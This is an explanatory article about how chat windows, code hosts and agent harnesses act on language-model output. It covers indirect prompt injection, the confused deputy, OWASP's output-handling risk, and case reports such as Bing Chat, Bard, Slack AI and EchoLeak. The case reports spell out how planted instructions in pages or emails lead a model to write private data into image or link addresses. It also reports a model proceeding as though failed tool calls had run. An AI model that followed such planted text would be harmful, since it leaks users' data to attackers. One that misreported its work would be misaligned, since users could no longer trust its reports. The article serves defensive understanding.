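# Agent text that downstream systems parse as commands

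## How text from a model becomes an action

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and continues it with more tokens. Tokens are its only output, so it cannot itself open a web page, send an email or delete a file. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Products built on LLMs can do these things because another program reads the tokens, recognises part of them as an instruction and carries it out.

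A downstream parser is any program that reads a model's output and acts on parts of it, such as a chat window, a bot, a command shell or an agent framework. The action is usually wanted. It becomes a problem when the parser acts on text that nobody with the right to give a command meant as one. An attacker may have caused the model to write that text, or the model may only have been quoting an example.

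### One reply, three parsers

Suppose a software team plans its summer picnic with the help of an AI assistant, and the model writes this:

```
The picnic is on Friday. Here is the map:

![Map of the park](https://example.com/map.png)

@alex is bringing the food.

/label ~social

CALL get_weather {"location": "Paris"}
```

In a plain text editor these are just characters. Nothing loads, nobody hears about the food, and the weather stays unknown.

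Chat products commonly display a model's reply as Markdown, a notation in which punctuation marks stand for formatting. An image is written as an exclamation mark, a description in square brackets and an address in round brackets. The code-hosting site GitHub's specification for its own dialect of Markdown shows this text becoming an HTML `img` element, which tells a browser to show a picture from a given address. Once the chat page has made this conversion, the reader's browser requests the file from that address, using the reader's own device and network connection.

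When someone opens the picture, the server at example.com can record the time, the network address the request came from, and the full web address requested, including anything after the file name. This hardly matters for a park map, but it matters a good deal when the model has private material in its context, because the web address can include text from that material. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) lists such requests, often triggered by a Markdown image, among the ways stolen data reaches an attacker.

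Exfiltration means sending private data to someone who is not entitled to it. A leak is zero-click if it requires no click or other deliberate act by the victim at the time. An image that loads automatically can leak data this way, while an ordinary link can leak it only when someone follows the link.

Developers can stop the picture from loading in several ways. One is output sanitisation, which removes, escapes or rewrites the parts of model output that a downstream parser would act on. (Escaping a character marks it so that the parser displays it instead of acting on it.) GitHub sanitises the HTML on its own site after converting it from Markdown, but the developers of each chat product make their own choice. Another is an allowlist, which permits only listed items, such as web domains. A content security policy (CSP) is a set of rules from a web page that limits which addresses the browser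 may load content from. If the chat page's policy allows images only from listed domains and example.com is not among them, the browser never sends the request, and the team sees a gap where the map should be.

The assistant might also post the same reply as a comment on GitLab, a code host. GitLab's quick actions are commands that begin with a slash, stand on their own line and run when someone saves the comment. For example, the line `/label ~social` makes GitLab's server attach the label "social" to the discussion. Which commands work depends partly on the project role of the account that saves the comment, whether it belongs to a bot or to an employee who pasted in the reply. The syntax doesn't record who wrote the command.

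Some GitLab quick actions have larger effects than adding a label, including commands that close an issue, approve a proposed change, merge it into the code or start an automated build. Another command, used in comments on a commit (a saved change to the code), creates a version tag. In GitLab's example, the first line of the comment is an ordinary sentence about a release being ready, and the second line is the command.

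The mention of Alex follows a looser rule. When GitHub introduced mentions in *Mention @somebody. They're notified* (2011), putting an at-sign before a username anywhere in a discussion notified that person and subscribed them to later updates. A mention doesn't need its own line and can appear in the middle of normal prose. GitHub's servers send the notice, but it appears to come from the commenting account.

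Sometimes the command starts another AI system. In GitHub's tooling for automated agents, a comment with the command `/review` can start an agent that reads a code change and posts remarks on it. The workflow's configuration sets the agent's permissions. GitHub gives the agent read-only access and routes its writes through separate, validated operations.

The last parser is a harness, the software that feeds text to a model, extracts its tool calls and runs them. A tool call is a model's request that the harness run a named function with given arguments. The picnic reply uses an invented marker for a tool call, the word CALL at the start of a line. A harness that recognizes this marker would find the line, read the function name and the location, run its own `get_weather` code and add the forecast to the model's input. The model's next message could then mention rain. OpenAI describes the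 same sequence to developers, with the code running "on the application side".

The function runs with whatever files, passwords and network access the harness has. A weather lookup needs almost none of that. But Anthropic publishes ready-made definitions for tools that execute shell commands, edit files and control a browser, and the developer's own program runs these. Anthropic's servers run a few others, such as web search.

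Whether a line is a command depends on which program reads it. The chat window shows `/label ~social` as text, and GitLab does not treat the word CALL as a command. A developer who checks a reply for dangerous content therefore has to know which programs will read it, which is hard because replies get copied, forwarded and stored.

### In-band control and structured channels

All three parsers in the picnic example rely on in-band control, meaning that commands travel in the same stream of text as ordinary content and only syntax tells them apart. The alternative is a structured channel, which carries commands on a separate, typed path so that free text cannot become a command. On a typed path, every field has a declared kind of value, and the receiving program reads commands from a known field instead of searching for them in prose.

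Tool calling has moved from calls written in the text of a reply towards calls placed in separate blocks. Under the older format in Anthropic's *Legacy tool use*, the model wrote each call into its reply as XML, a notation that wraps text in named tags. The developer's code stopped the model at the closing tag, extracted the function name and arguments from the tags, ran the function and pasted the result back in. In the current format, a reply is a list of blocks, each with a type. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives an example in which a "text" block contains a sentence about checking the weather, and the "tool_use" block after it contains an identifier, the function name and the arguments. A harness that runs only "tool_use" blocks would ignore an exact copy of the call in a "text" block.

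Anthropic's rule of thumb for developers is that if they are writing a regex (a search pattern for text) to extract a decision from a model's reply, that decision should have been a tool call.

The separation between tool calls and ordinary text is less complete than it looks to a developer. The model outputs a single stream of tokens, which software then has to split into blocks. In vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, one parser searches the output for a marker that opens the tool calls and returns the calls separately from the ordinary content. If the extraction fails with an error, the parser returns the entire output as ordinary content and reports no tool calls. A structured channel can therefore depend on in-band control at the level below, and how reliably it separates calls from text depends on whether ordinary text can reproduce the marker.

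A typed tool call determines which function runs, but not how the next program interprets the text in its arguments. For example, a call to a shell tool passes a string, which the shell then parses by its own rules.

### Commands that nobody meant to give

In-band control causes trouble even when nobody is attacking. The OpenJDK project, which develops the open-source version of Java, uses a bot called Skara that reads comments for slash commands. A human contributor once ended a comment with the sign-off "/Erik". Skara replied that "erik" was not a known command and listed the valid ones, as Liden reported to the bot's developers in *Anything starting with a "/" is treated as a command*. The developers have since marked the report as fixed. The only harm was an unnecessary reply, but a contributor whose name matched a real command could have triggered it by accident.

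Code hosts tighten their syntax to make such accidents rarer. GitHub's *Command Triggers*, part of the documentation for the agent tooling above, requires a command to be the first word of a comment, so mentioning it elsewhere does nothing. This helps a lot, but a comment that starts with the command in order to explain it can still trigger it.

Language models are unusually prone to this sort of accident because people constantly ask them to explain commands, write manuals and give examples. In *Cursor Tool Call Injection Vulnerability*, a post on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reported that when the editor's assistant discussed the syntax of tool calls, the editor returned an error saying it could not find the tool in the example. This is one user's account, but the error message is decent evidence that the editor treated the example as a real call, since it would not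 otherwise have looked for the tool.

The opposite mistake happens too. Another user of the same editor reported, in *MCP tool calls rendered as raw &lt;mcp&gt; text tags*, that real tool calls were appearing in the chat as plain text. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to tools.) The calls never ran, but the model continued as though the work was done.

### Indirect prompt injection

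In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types instructions meant to override the developer's. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the model will read on someone else's behalf, such as a web page, an email, a code comment or the result of an earlier tool call, and the model follows them. A single planted page can reach every user whose assistant reads it. Prompt injection works because the developer's instructions, the user's question and any outside content all reach the model as tokens in one sequence. McHugh cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre for the view that current models have no inherent way to distinguish data from instructions, so the risk may never go away entirely. The centre describes a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a program that is led to use its authority for someone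 who lacks it.

Most incidents combine this with a separate failure, and the two are easily confused. Suppose the park's website contains hidden text telling AI assistants to add a particular image to their replies. If the model complies, an outsider has chosen what the model writes. If the chat window then fetches the image, a downstream parser has also acted on the outsider's text. Either failure can occur alone. A window that displays the image line as plain characters leaks nothing through it, even if the hidden text has misled the model. Cursor's search for a tool that existed only in an example was a parsing failure with no attacker.

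McHugh's breakdown of attacks reflects the same division. Five of its seven components belong to the planted text. The other two belong to the surroundings: how the text got in, and the "return channel" that carries results back to the attacker. An attack that aims to steal data needs that channel, but one that aims to destroy data or have the model tell its user something false does not. Blocking image loading would therefore do nothing against the second kind.

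Developers have more control over the parser than over the model, because they write or choose the parser and can change its rules whenever they want. The nonprofit OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), which publishes well-known rankings of software risks, now gives advice along these lines. It tells designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit both what the model may do and what its outputs may reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

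### OWASP's category for the parser's failure

OWASP calls the second failure *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. It occurs when an application does too little to validate and sanitise a model's output before passing it to other components. OWASP reasons that whoever writes the prompt can steer the output, so an application that passes it on unchecked gives its users indirect access to those components.

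In the OWASP entry's examples, an application may pass model output straight to a system shell, which runs it. It may also send the output to a browser as JavaScript or Markdown, which can lead to cross-site scripting (XSS), where an attacker's code runs inside a page the victim trusts. Other examples include output used in database queries, file paths and email templates. In one scenario that needs no attacker, a general-purpose chatbot passes its reply unchecked to an extension that also accepts administrative commands, and the extension shuts itself down for maintenance.

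OWASP also says the damage is worse when the model has more privileges than its users are meant to have, when the application is exposed to indirect prompt injection, or when the application does not encode the model's output for its destination. Text that is harmless in a web page may not be harmless in a database query. OWASP's general advice is to treat the model like any other user and distrust what it sends.

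Improper output handling excludes overreliance, which OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* describes as users trusting a model's content too much and failing to check it. If the picnic reply gives the wrong day and the team believes it and turns up to an empty park, that is overreliance. Improper output handling roughly means that a program executed the text, as when the reply relabels a discussion that nobody wanted relabelled.

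OWASP does not always keep to this distinction. In one of its scenarios for improper output handling, a model invents the name of a software package, and a developer, rather than a downstream system, trusts the text and downloads a malicious package with that name.

The category has changed its name once and its number twice, which can confuse readers of older reports. OWASP's *LLM02* called it Insecure Output Handling. In the August 2026 edition it is LLM10, last on the list. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's guide to the changes, attributes the drop to the growing urgency of the other risks and notes that the entry's scope has widened. The entry now explicitly covers terminals that interpret control codes in model output and programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in a reply, as the chat window did with the picnic map.

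## The confused deputy and other theory of mixed data and commands

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short paper about the loss of a billing file some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

### How a compiler overwrote the bills

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX.

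Tymshare wanted to know which language features people used, so its staff made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler "home files license", which let it write files in its own directory. That directory also held the billing information, in a file called BILL.

Then a user gave BILL as the name of the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing information.

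No one here seems to have broken a rule. The user was entitled to run the compiler and to choose where the debugging output went. The compiler needed to write in SYSX to record the statistics. The operating system correctly found that the compiler had permission to write there. Together, these let the user destroy a file that the user had no right to change.

The compiler could write to the billing file, BILL, because it was in the same directory as STAT, not because anyone had decided it should have that access. A narrower permission would not have solved the problem. If the compiler could write only to STAT, a user could still name STAT as the debugging file and ruin the statistics.

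Hardy also rejects fixing the problem by having the compiler check the file name. The compiler can't refuse names in other directories, because people have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse everything in SYSX either, since some users may have legitimate access to that directory. Banning only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

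Hardy also points out that the debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when the staff gave the compiler its new permission, although nobody had changed the code. Something similar happens when a chat product starts displaying images. Replies that were harmless the day before can now trigger requests to strangers' servers, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Names and permissions

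The compiler had the authority of the user who ran it, as well as the licence for SYSX that Tymshare had given it. But a request to open a file contained only a name, so the compiler could not indicate which of the two authorities it was using, and the operating system would accept either.

This kind of permission is called ambient authority. It applies to whatever a program does, without being named in the request. According to Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977*, the compiler's permissions depended on "who it was, not what it was asked to do".

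Tymshare first tried an operation that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. With the user's authority selected, the request to open BILL would fail. This worked for the compiler, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs also had authority over things other than files. The rules for when a program could open a file were already unwieldy, with fourteen "and"s and "or"s when Hardy last wrote them down.

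Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT and use it whenever it recorded statistics. It would write the debugging output using a capability that the user handed over. A user with no right to write BILL would have no capability for that file to hand over, so the compiler would never need to inspect a file name.

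A car park attendant who has a master key and fetches whichever car a customer describes can be tricked into handing your car to a stranger. If the attendant has no keys and needs yours to fetch the car, a stranger can't get it just by describing it, even if the attendant is just as gullible.

Hardy reports that systems built on capabilities were smaller than equivalent systems built on access lists, which record who may use each resource. He had a stake in this claim, as a senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system used capabilities throughout. The argument about the compiler doesn't depend on this claim.

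### Finding the deputy in an AI system

Definitions of the confused deputy vary, and the differences matter once there is a model in the picture. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a formal one. Let (o, r) be a privilege, a pair that picks out one kind of access to one resource. There is a confused deputy when a user U and a deputy D meet four conditions:

1. U lacks the privilege: (o, r) ∉ Priv(U).
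2. D has it: (o, r) ∈ Priv(D).
3. U sends D a request.
4. D exercises the privilege as a consequence of that request.

This covers the overwritten bills, but it is too broad, because it also covers normal runs of the compiler, in which nothing went wrong. In every normal run, the compiler wrote to STAT, a file the user had no right to write to, so all four conditions hold.

Alan Karp, a capability researcher, gave a better short definition in a reply to Miller (2026) in the mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*: a confused deputy "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." This covers the compiler's use of BILL, because the user supplied that name, but not its use of the statistics file, whose name was part of the compiler.

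Karp's version suggests finding the deputy in a system built around an LLM by identifying the program that acted, then checking whose permission it used and who chose the target. In the AI rows below, the attacker planted text that the model read.

| What happens | Deputy | Authority used | Who chose the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compiler overwrites a billing file | The compiler | Its licence for the system directory | The user who ran it |
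| A chat window loads an image named in a reply | The reader's browser | The reader's session and network connection | The attacker, through the model |
| A code host runs a slash command in a bot's comment | The code host's server | The bot account's role in the project | The attacker, through the model |
| A harness runs a tool call | The harness | The harness's files, passwords and network access | The attacker, through the model |

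The model is missing from the second column because it only writes text. People often call the whole agent a confused deputy, which is fine as shorthand but makes it sound as though the model is the only thing a developer could fix.

Some authors also use "confused deputy" for a narrower situation. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), the user giving the commands lacks permission. For example, an employee asks an assistant for everyone's salaries, which the assistant can read in the personnel database but the employee can't. In an indirect prompt injection, the user may be fully entitled to the data. The person who lacks permission is whoever planted the text, and they may never have used the system.

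The browser is the least obvious deputy in the table because fetching an image takes no special privilege, and anyone can request a file from example.com. It counts as a deputy because it can send the user's private text, which an outsider doesn't have, once the model has put that text into an image address. Nothing in the request shows whether the user wanted it sent.

Even a chatbot with no tools can have a deputy if other software acts on its output. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, leaked data through an automatically loaded image. A closely related web vulnerability is cross-site request forgery, in which one website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site with the visitor's login attached.

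A harness becomes a deputy when it checks too little before running a call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limited which tools a model could call. None, by default, applied a mandatory check on whether the particular values in a call were authorised. (The paper calls the first kind of limit "capability gating", which has little to do with Hardy's capabilities.)

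In a test with a mock payment system, Mellafe Zuvic had LangChain's default code process a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The code ran the call, which named a real tool and gave an account number of the right type. Developers can add their own check, so the finding applies only to systems without one.

There can also be several deputies in a row. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who authorises one agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes on this request, but not the rule that the job was read-only, to a second agent that handles finance. The second agent has valid credentials, so the payment service accepts its instruction.

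The payment service at the end of this chain can identify the agent that called it, but it receives no record that a stranger's email prompted the call. Each program checked at most the program immediately before it. Adding stricter checks to one program helps only if the information they need reaches it, and here the read-only limit was lost at the first handover.

### The Instagram takeovers

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts using Meta's own support assistant, an AI tool for people who had lost access to their accounts. Meta had announced in March that its AI support would be able to reset passwords, 404 Media reported. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. The attackers defaced accounts including the Obama White House's, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

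Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, states that the tool worked as intended. Meta blames a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address given by the requester belonged to the account. As a result, the system sent password-reset links to strangers. Krebs on Security describes a video posted by hackers in which the assistant links a new address to the account and sends a code there. The two descriptions differ on this step, but in both, the system never established that the requester owned the account.

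Meta's system used its power to reset passwords on accounts that strangers had named. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* uses Hardy's term "confused deputy" for this, and the incident also fits Karp's definition.

It wasn't a parsing flaw, though. The attackers made their requests directly to the assistant, which was built to take requests from users. Nobody hid a command in text that was supposed to be content. The attack would have worked just as well if Meta had replaced the conversation with a web form with separate typed fields for the account and the email address. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, thought the case hardly counted as prompt injection.

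A check on ownership would have stopped the attack. Stack Overflow's article adds that such a check has to rely on the logged-in session, because the attacker controls everything in the conversation. Meta disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and said it would fix the check before relaunching.

The bot that answered a contributor's sign-off of "/Erik" had the opposite problem, because it parsed ordinary text as a command but nobody gained any authority from it. An image that leaks a private conversation involves both failures. An ordinary permission check won't catch it, because the user is allowed to read the conversation and the browser is allowed to load images.

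### Telephone tones, database queries and log lines

Engineers had dealt with in-band control several times before language models. The best-known case is the telephone network. For decades, AT&T's long-distance equipment in the United States sent control signals as tones on the same lines that carried voices. A 2,600-hertz tone marked a line as free, and other tones gave the number to connect. Callers who learned to play these tones could make calls without paying.

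The telephone companies eventually moved the signals onto separate data links, a change that AT&T began in 1976. A caller could still whistle at 2,600 hertz, but the tone no longer worked as a command. Signalling System No. 7, which became the international standard for these links, largely accepted messages from anyone connected to it, and criminals who obtained access have used it to intercept text messages. A separate channel keeps callers' voices from becoming commands, but someone still has to control who can use it.

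Databases had the same trouble with SQL, the language in which programs send them queries. Suppose a website looks up customers by surname and builds each query by pasting the surname between single quotation marks. The name O'Brien breaks the query, because the database takes the apostrophe as the end of the name and tries to read "Brien" as part of the query. In an SQL injection attack, someone exploits this mistake on purpose by typing text that the database will read as an instruction.

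Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the query with a blank where the surname belongs, and the program sends the surname separately, so the database treats whatever arrives in the blank as a value. It then handles O'Brien correctly, and if an attacker enters a command, it searches for a customer with that text as a surname.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes how slowly this fix spread. People first identified SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010. Better defaults made the flaw rare only after about a decade of breaches.

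The GitHub Actions case is closest to what happens with language models. GitHub Actions runs automated jobs for software projects, such as building and testing code. The program that carries out each job, called the runner, used to accept certain commands as specially formatted lines in the job's printed output. One of these, `set-env`, set environment variables, which are named settings that later programs read. Another, `add-path`, changed the list of places where the system looks for programs.

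Jobs also print text that other people wrote, such as the title of a bug report. If that text contained a line in the right format, the runner would execute it as though the job's author had written it. NIST's record of the flaw, *CVE-2020-15228 Detail*, describes the result as changes to these settings "without the intention of the workflow or action author." In Hardy's terms, the runner was the deputy, and the job's author supplied the authority.

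GitHub (2020) rated the flaw moderate. Wilhelm, the Google researcher whose findings SecurityWeek reported, thought that an attacker who controlled environment variables could in most cases run code.

GitHub's stopgap was for a job to turn off command reading before printing untrusted text, then turn it back on with a random token that changed on every run. This is still in-band control, but an outsider who can't guess the token can't imitate the command that turns reading back on. The lasting fix was for jobs to write these settings to dedicated files, so that a printed line could no longer change them.

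GitHub had patched the specific flaws by November 2020, but it concluded that only disabling the two commands would close the route completely. It had found no evidence of exploitation, and it disabled them that month. SonarSource, which makes code-checking tools, notes that the runner still reads other commands from printed output and that a setting can re-enable the two disabled ones.

### How far the SQL analogy goes

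Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because it leads web developers to expect a cure like the parameterised query. His warning is right about a model's input, but Willison's comparison holds for its output, which downstream systems may parse as commands.

The program that reads a model's output has a fixed grammar. GitLab's server treats certain lines as quick actions and ignores the rest, and a Markdown converter has rules for what counts as an image. A developer can therefore find out exactly which strings will trigger an action, and can escape them or move the commands to a structured channel. This may be laborious, especially when several programs read the same reply, but the problem has a correct solution for each program.

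A language model's input has no grammar that separates instructions from data. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to judge whether a CV meets the job's requirements. If the CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, the model may comply. A database can keep a query separate from a surname entered as data because its designers gave the two different roles, but the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens.

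Developers can label outside content as data and train models to give it less weight. David C considers both useful for making attacks harder, but neither guarantees that the model will respect the label. Blocking known attack phrases is also unreliable, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

The analogy with parameterised queries is imperfect even on the output side. A parameterised query is safe because a programmer wrote it and the outsider controls only the value in the blank. A model issuing a tool call chooses the tool as well as the values, which is more like letting the outsider help write the query. A structured channel can guarantee that a sentence in a summary is never executed as a payment, but not that the user intended a payment sent through the payment channel.

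### The lethal trifecta

If nobody can reliably stop a model from following planted instructions, the next best thing is to know when following them would cause serious harm. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gives a simple test for the risk of data theft. An AI system is in danger if it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world.

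The test predicts that an attacker can steal data from any system with all three features, whichever company made the model, and that removing any one of them will prevent the theft, even if the model is still just as easy to fool.

People often apply the test by counting an agent's tools, which can give the wrong answer. Data can also leave through a chat window that loads images or a link that the user might click. A chatbot that remembers past conversations, summarises web pages and displays pictures therefore meets all three conditions.

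Willison's evidence is a long list of products that researchers had shown to be vulnerable to such attacks, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to three cases in the weeks before the June 2025 post. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave. This is what one would expect if the test were right. But a list of successful attacks can't show how many products with all three features have resisted attack, so it supports a claim about "many systems" better than one about "any system".

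OpenAI has since built Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network requests to keep data from being sent out. The feature reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026 and doesn't try to keep planted instructions away from the model. In one of the *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* on his weblog, Willison approved of the design because it enforces the limits with fixed rules, which a cleverly worded message can't override. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings must offer less protection.

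The best evidence against the test comes from Anthropic. In 2026 it commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code, its programming agent, in "auto mode", where software approves or blocks actions without asking the user each time. None of the firm's 720 attempts, across 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

If the attempts were independent, this impressive result would suggest a success rate below about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But many attempts shared a scenario, so they weren't fully independent, and real attackers can keep changing their approach until something works. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could catch a malicious software package that a project's own instructions tell the agent to install. He has long held that stopping 99% of attacks isn't good enough, because attackers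 will look for the other 1%.

The trifecta covers only theft of data. The Instagram attackers didn't need the assistant to reveal anything, since a password reset was enough.

### When the task needs the dangerous permission

Capabilities would have protected Tymshare's billing file, BILL, because the user had no right to write to it. But an AI agent's user often has the right that the attacker wants to exploit, and has deliberately lent it to the agent.

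Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the invoices in their inbox, and it pays a fraudulent one. The user gave the assistant permission to read invoices and make payments for exactly this kind of action, so a capability to make payments would have worked as designed without preventing the loss.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, prove a version of this objection. Their proof covers any monitor that decides whether to allow an action based on the agent, the purpose, the category of data and the destination, but ignores the content of the message. If such a monitor permits a harmless message to a destination that outsiders can see, it must also permit the same agent to send a secret there under the same purpose and data category, because the monitor's inputs are identical in both cases.

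DelegateGuard gives each agent a limited set of capabilities. In one experiment, attacks on 45 workflows run by a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, caused 38 to leak data without protection and 9 to leak data with DelegateGuard. All 9 were code reviews in which the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. DelegateGuard blocked every attempt to send data somewhere the user hadn't authorised, but it couldn't distinguish a good review comment from one containing a secret.

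Inspecting the content has its own drawbacks. In a related test, a monitor that blocked any message containing the secret stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because those tasks required showing the secret to someone entitled to see it. A less crude monitor would presumably block less, but it would have to judge what a message means, which brings back some of the uncertainty that fixed rules were supposed to remove.

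Capability theorists have a partial answer, scattered across several sources. Part of it is that "permission to make payments" is far too broad a capability. Matt Rice, in the thread that Miller started, describes the remedy as making users' actions supply their own authority, so that deputies don't wield authority on behalf of others. On that view, a user who wants to pay the plumber should hand over a capability to pay only the plumber, so that an invoice from anyone else would have no effect.

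This works well when the user knows the target in advance. It doesn't work for "pay whatever invoices have come in", because the user has asked the agent to take the target from a document that a stranger wrote. The request itself now separates names from permissions, the problem Hardy blamed for the lost bills.

Hardy distinguishes the confused deputy from its "companion problem", the Trojan horse, which is a program that abuses the authority users lend it by running it. KeyKOS had additional facilities for dealing with Trojan horses. An agent that has read a malicious invoice is in much the same position as a Trojan horse, since it holds the user's authority and may be following someone else's instructions.

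CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, attaches what it calls capabilities to pieces of data. Replying to Karp (2025), in *Capabilities and prompt injection*, Mark Miller, another capability researcher, wrote that these sounded more like taint tracking, which means recording where data came from and restricting its use accordingly. Miller thought this could be very valuable against innocent mistakes, but that stopping code that might be malicious would require controlling every flow of information through the program, and that such a strict system would reject too much correct code.

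The objection is right about the hardest cases, and the capability theorists mostly don't deny it. David C relays a blunter rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A model that has read a stranger's invoice could then do only what the stranger could do. Since strangers can't make payments from the user's account, the rule would prevent the fraud but also block the payment to the honest plumber.

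Before the agent can pay the plumber, something other than the model has to approve the account. Mellafe Zuvic proposes a list of verified accounts that a person maintains and the model can't change. The agent can pay any account on the list up to a set amount, but it can't pay a new supplier's first invoice until someone adds the account.

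## Case reports: images and links that send data when displayed

Many companies have built chat products that display any image the model's reply includes, and displaying an image hardly seems like an action compared with making a payment. Since 2023, researchers have used such images, and sometimes links, to extract private data from products made by Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, GitHub and others.

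### How the data gets out

When a model's output includes an image, the reader's browser requests it from whatever address the model wrote. If the model writes a password from its context into that address, whoever runs the server can read the password in the server's log.

The server receives the request even if it has no picture to send back. If it returns nothing, the reader sees a broken image, but a single transparent pixel is invisible.

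This works without a fault in the browser. Web pages have always loaded images from other sites, and marketers have long put tiny images in emails to learn who opens them. A marketer's image address can contain only what the marketer knew before sending the email, but a model writes the address after reading the user's files and can include their contents in it.

A link can carry the same text but needs a click, which gives the reader a chance to notice that something is wrong. That chance is small because the model also writes the link's visible text, and people have no particular reason to distrust their own assistant.

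Link previews can send data without anyone clicking the link. When someone posts a link in a messaging app, the app often adds a small card with the page's title and a picture, and many apps use their own servers to fetch the page for this card. If an assistant posts its replies in such an app, the text in a link's address can reach the linked site as soon as the reply appears. The browser's content security policy can't prevent this, because the browser isn't making the request.

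### The first disclosures, 2023 and 2024

One of the earliest cases involved Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that could read the web page its user was viewing. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes a test in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger put instructions on a page, in the sort of text that a commenter or an advertiser could supply. A couple of turns into the conversation, the model's reply included an image whose address contained a summary of the page and the chat, including a secret from further down the page. When the browser loaded the image, it sent the summary to Rehberger's server. Rehberger built in the delay to show that planted text could control the model for longer than one reply.

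Rehberger reported this on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him about a fix on 15 June. At least part of the fix was a content security policy that let the page load images from only a few Bing addresses.

OpenAI had not yet fixed the same flaw in ChatGPT when Embrace The Red published that account. In December 2023, OpenAI began checking image addresses before ChatGPT's website displayed the images, but Rehberger found that the check still let some data through. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude the same year.

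Google's Bard already had a content security policy when Rehberger and two other researchers tested it that autumn. The policy allowed Google's own domains, but one of Google's services let anyone host a small program on one of them. The researchers hosted a program that recorded any data it received through Bard's image requests. Google fixed this within about a month, but the same weakness, an allowed domain that outsiders can use for their own purposes, recurred in most of the serious cases that followed.

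GitHub Copilot Chat had this vulnerability in 2024. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* lists earlier examples, including ChatGPT, Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google's NotebookLM. It gives a general rule that a chat interface is vulnerable if it handles both private and untrusted data and displays Markdown images. GitHub fixed the problem by no longer displaying images from untrusted domains.

Some vendors didn't accept at first that they had a flaw. Writer.com, which sells AI writing tools to businesses, initially told the researchers who reported its leak in late 2023 that it did not consider the leak a security issue.

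Slack had a similar disagreement over Slack AI, which answers questions from a company's messages. In August 2024 a security company showed that instructions posted in a public channel could affect the answers colleagues received. If a colleague asked about a password or key kept in a private channel, the answer could include a link with the secret in its address. Slack replied that it intended all members of a workspace to be able to search its public channels. It later released a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

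Slack's first answer was true, but it addressed the public channel, and the leaked text came from the private one. The attacker was allowed to post in the public channel and the colleague was allowed to read the private one, but the attacker's text determined where the private text was sent. Tymshare could have defended its compiler in much the same way, since each permission in that case was also valid.

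### EchoLeak

EchoLeak deserves a fuller description than the other cases, partly because the researchers who found it published a detailed account and partly because Microsoft had already installed most of the defences recommended after the earlier cases.

The flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. Before answering a question, Copilot searches the user's emails, files and Teams chats, and adds what it finds to the model's input. Only an organisation's staff can use Copilot, but anyone can email them, and Copilot's search could retrieve a stranger's email alongside internal documents.

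In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) gives the account of Aim Labs, the Aim Security research team that found the vulnerability. An attacker sends an email containing instructions, and the recipient doesn't need to open it. When the recipient later asks Copilot about something at work, Copilot retrieves the email and the model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into the address of an image. When the recipient's browser loads the image, it sends that information to the attacker.

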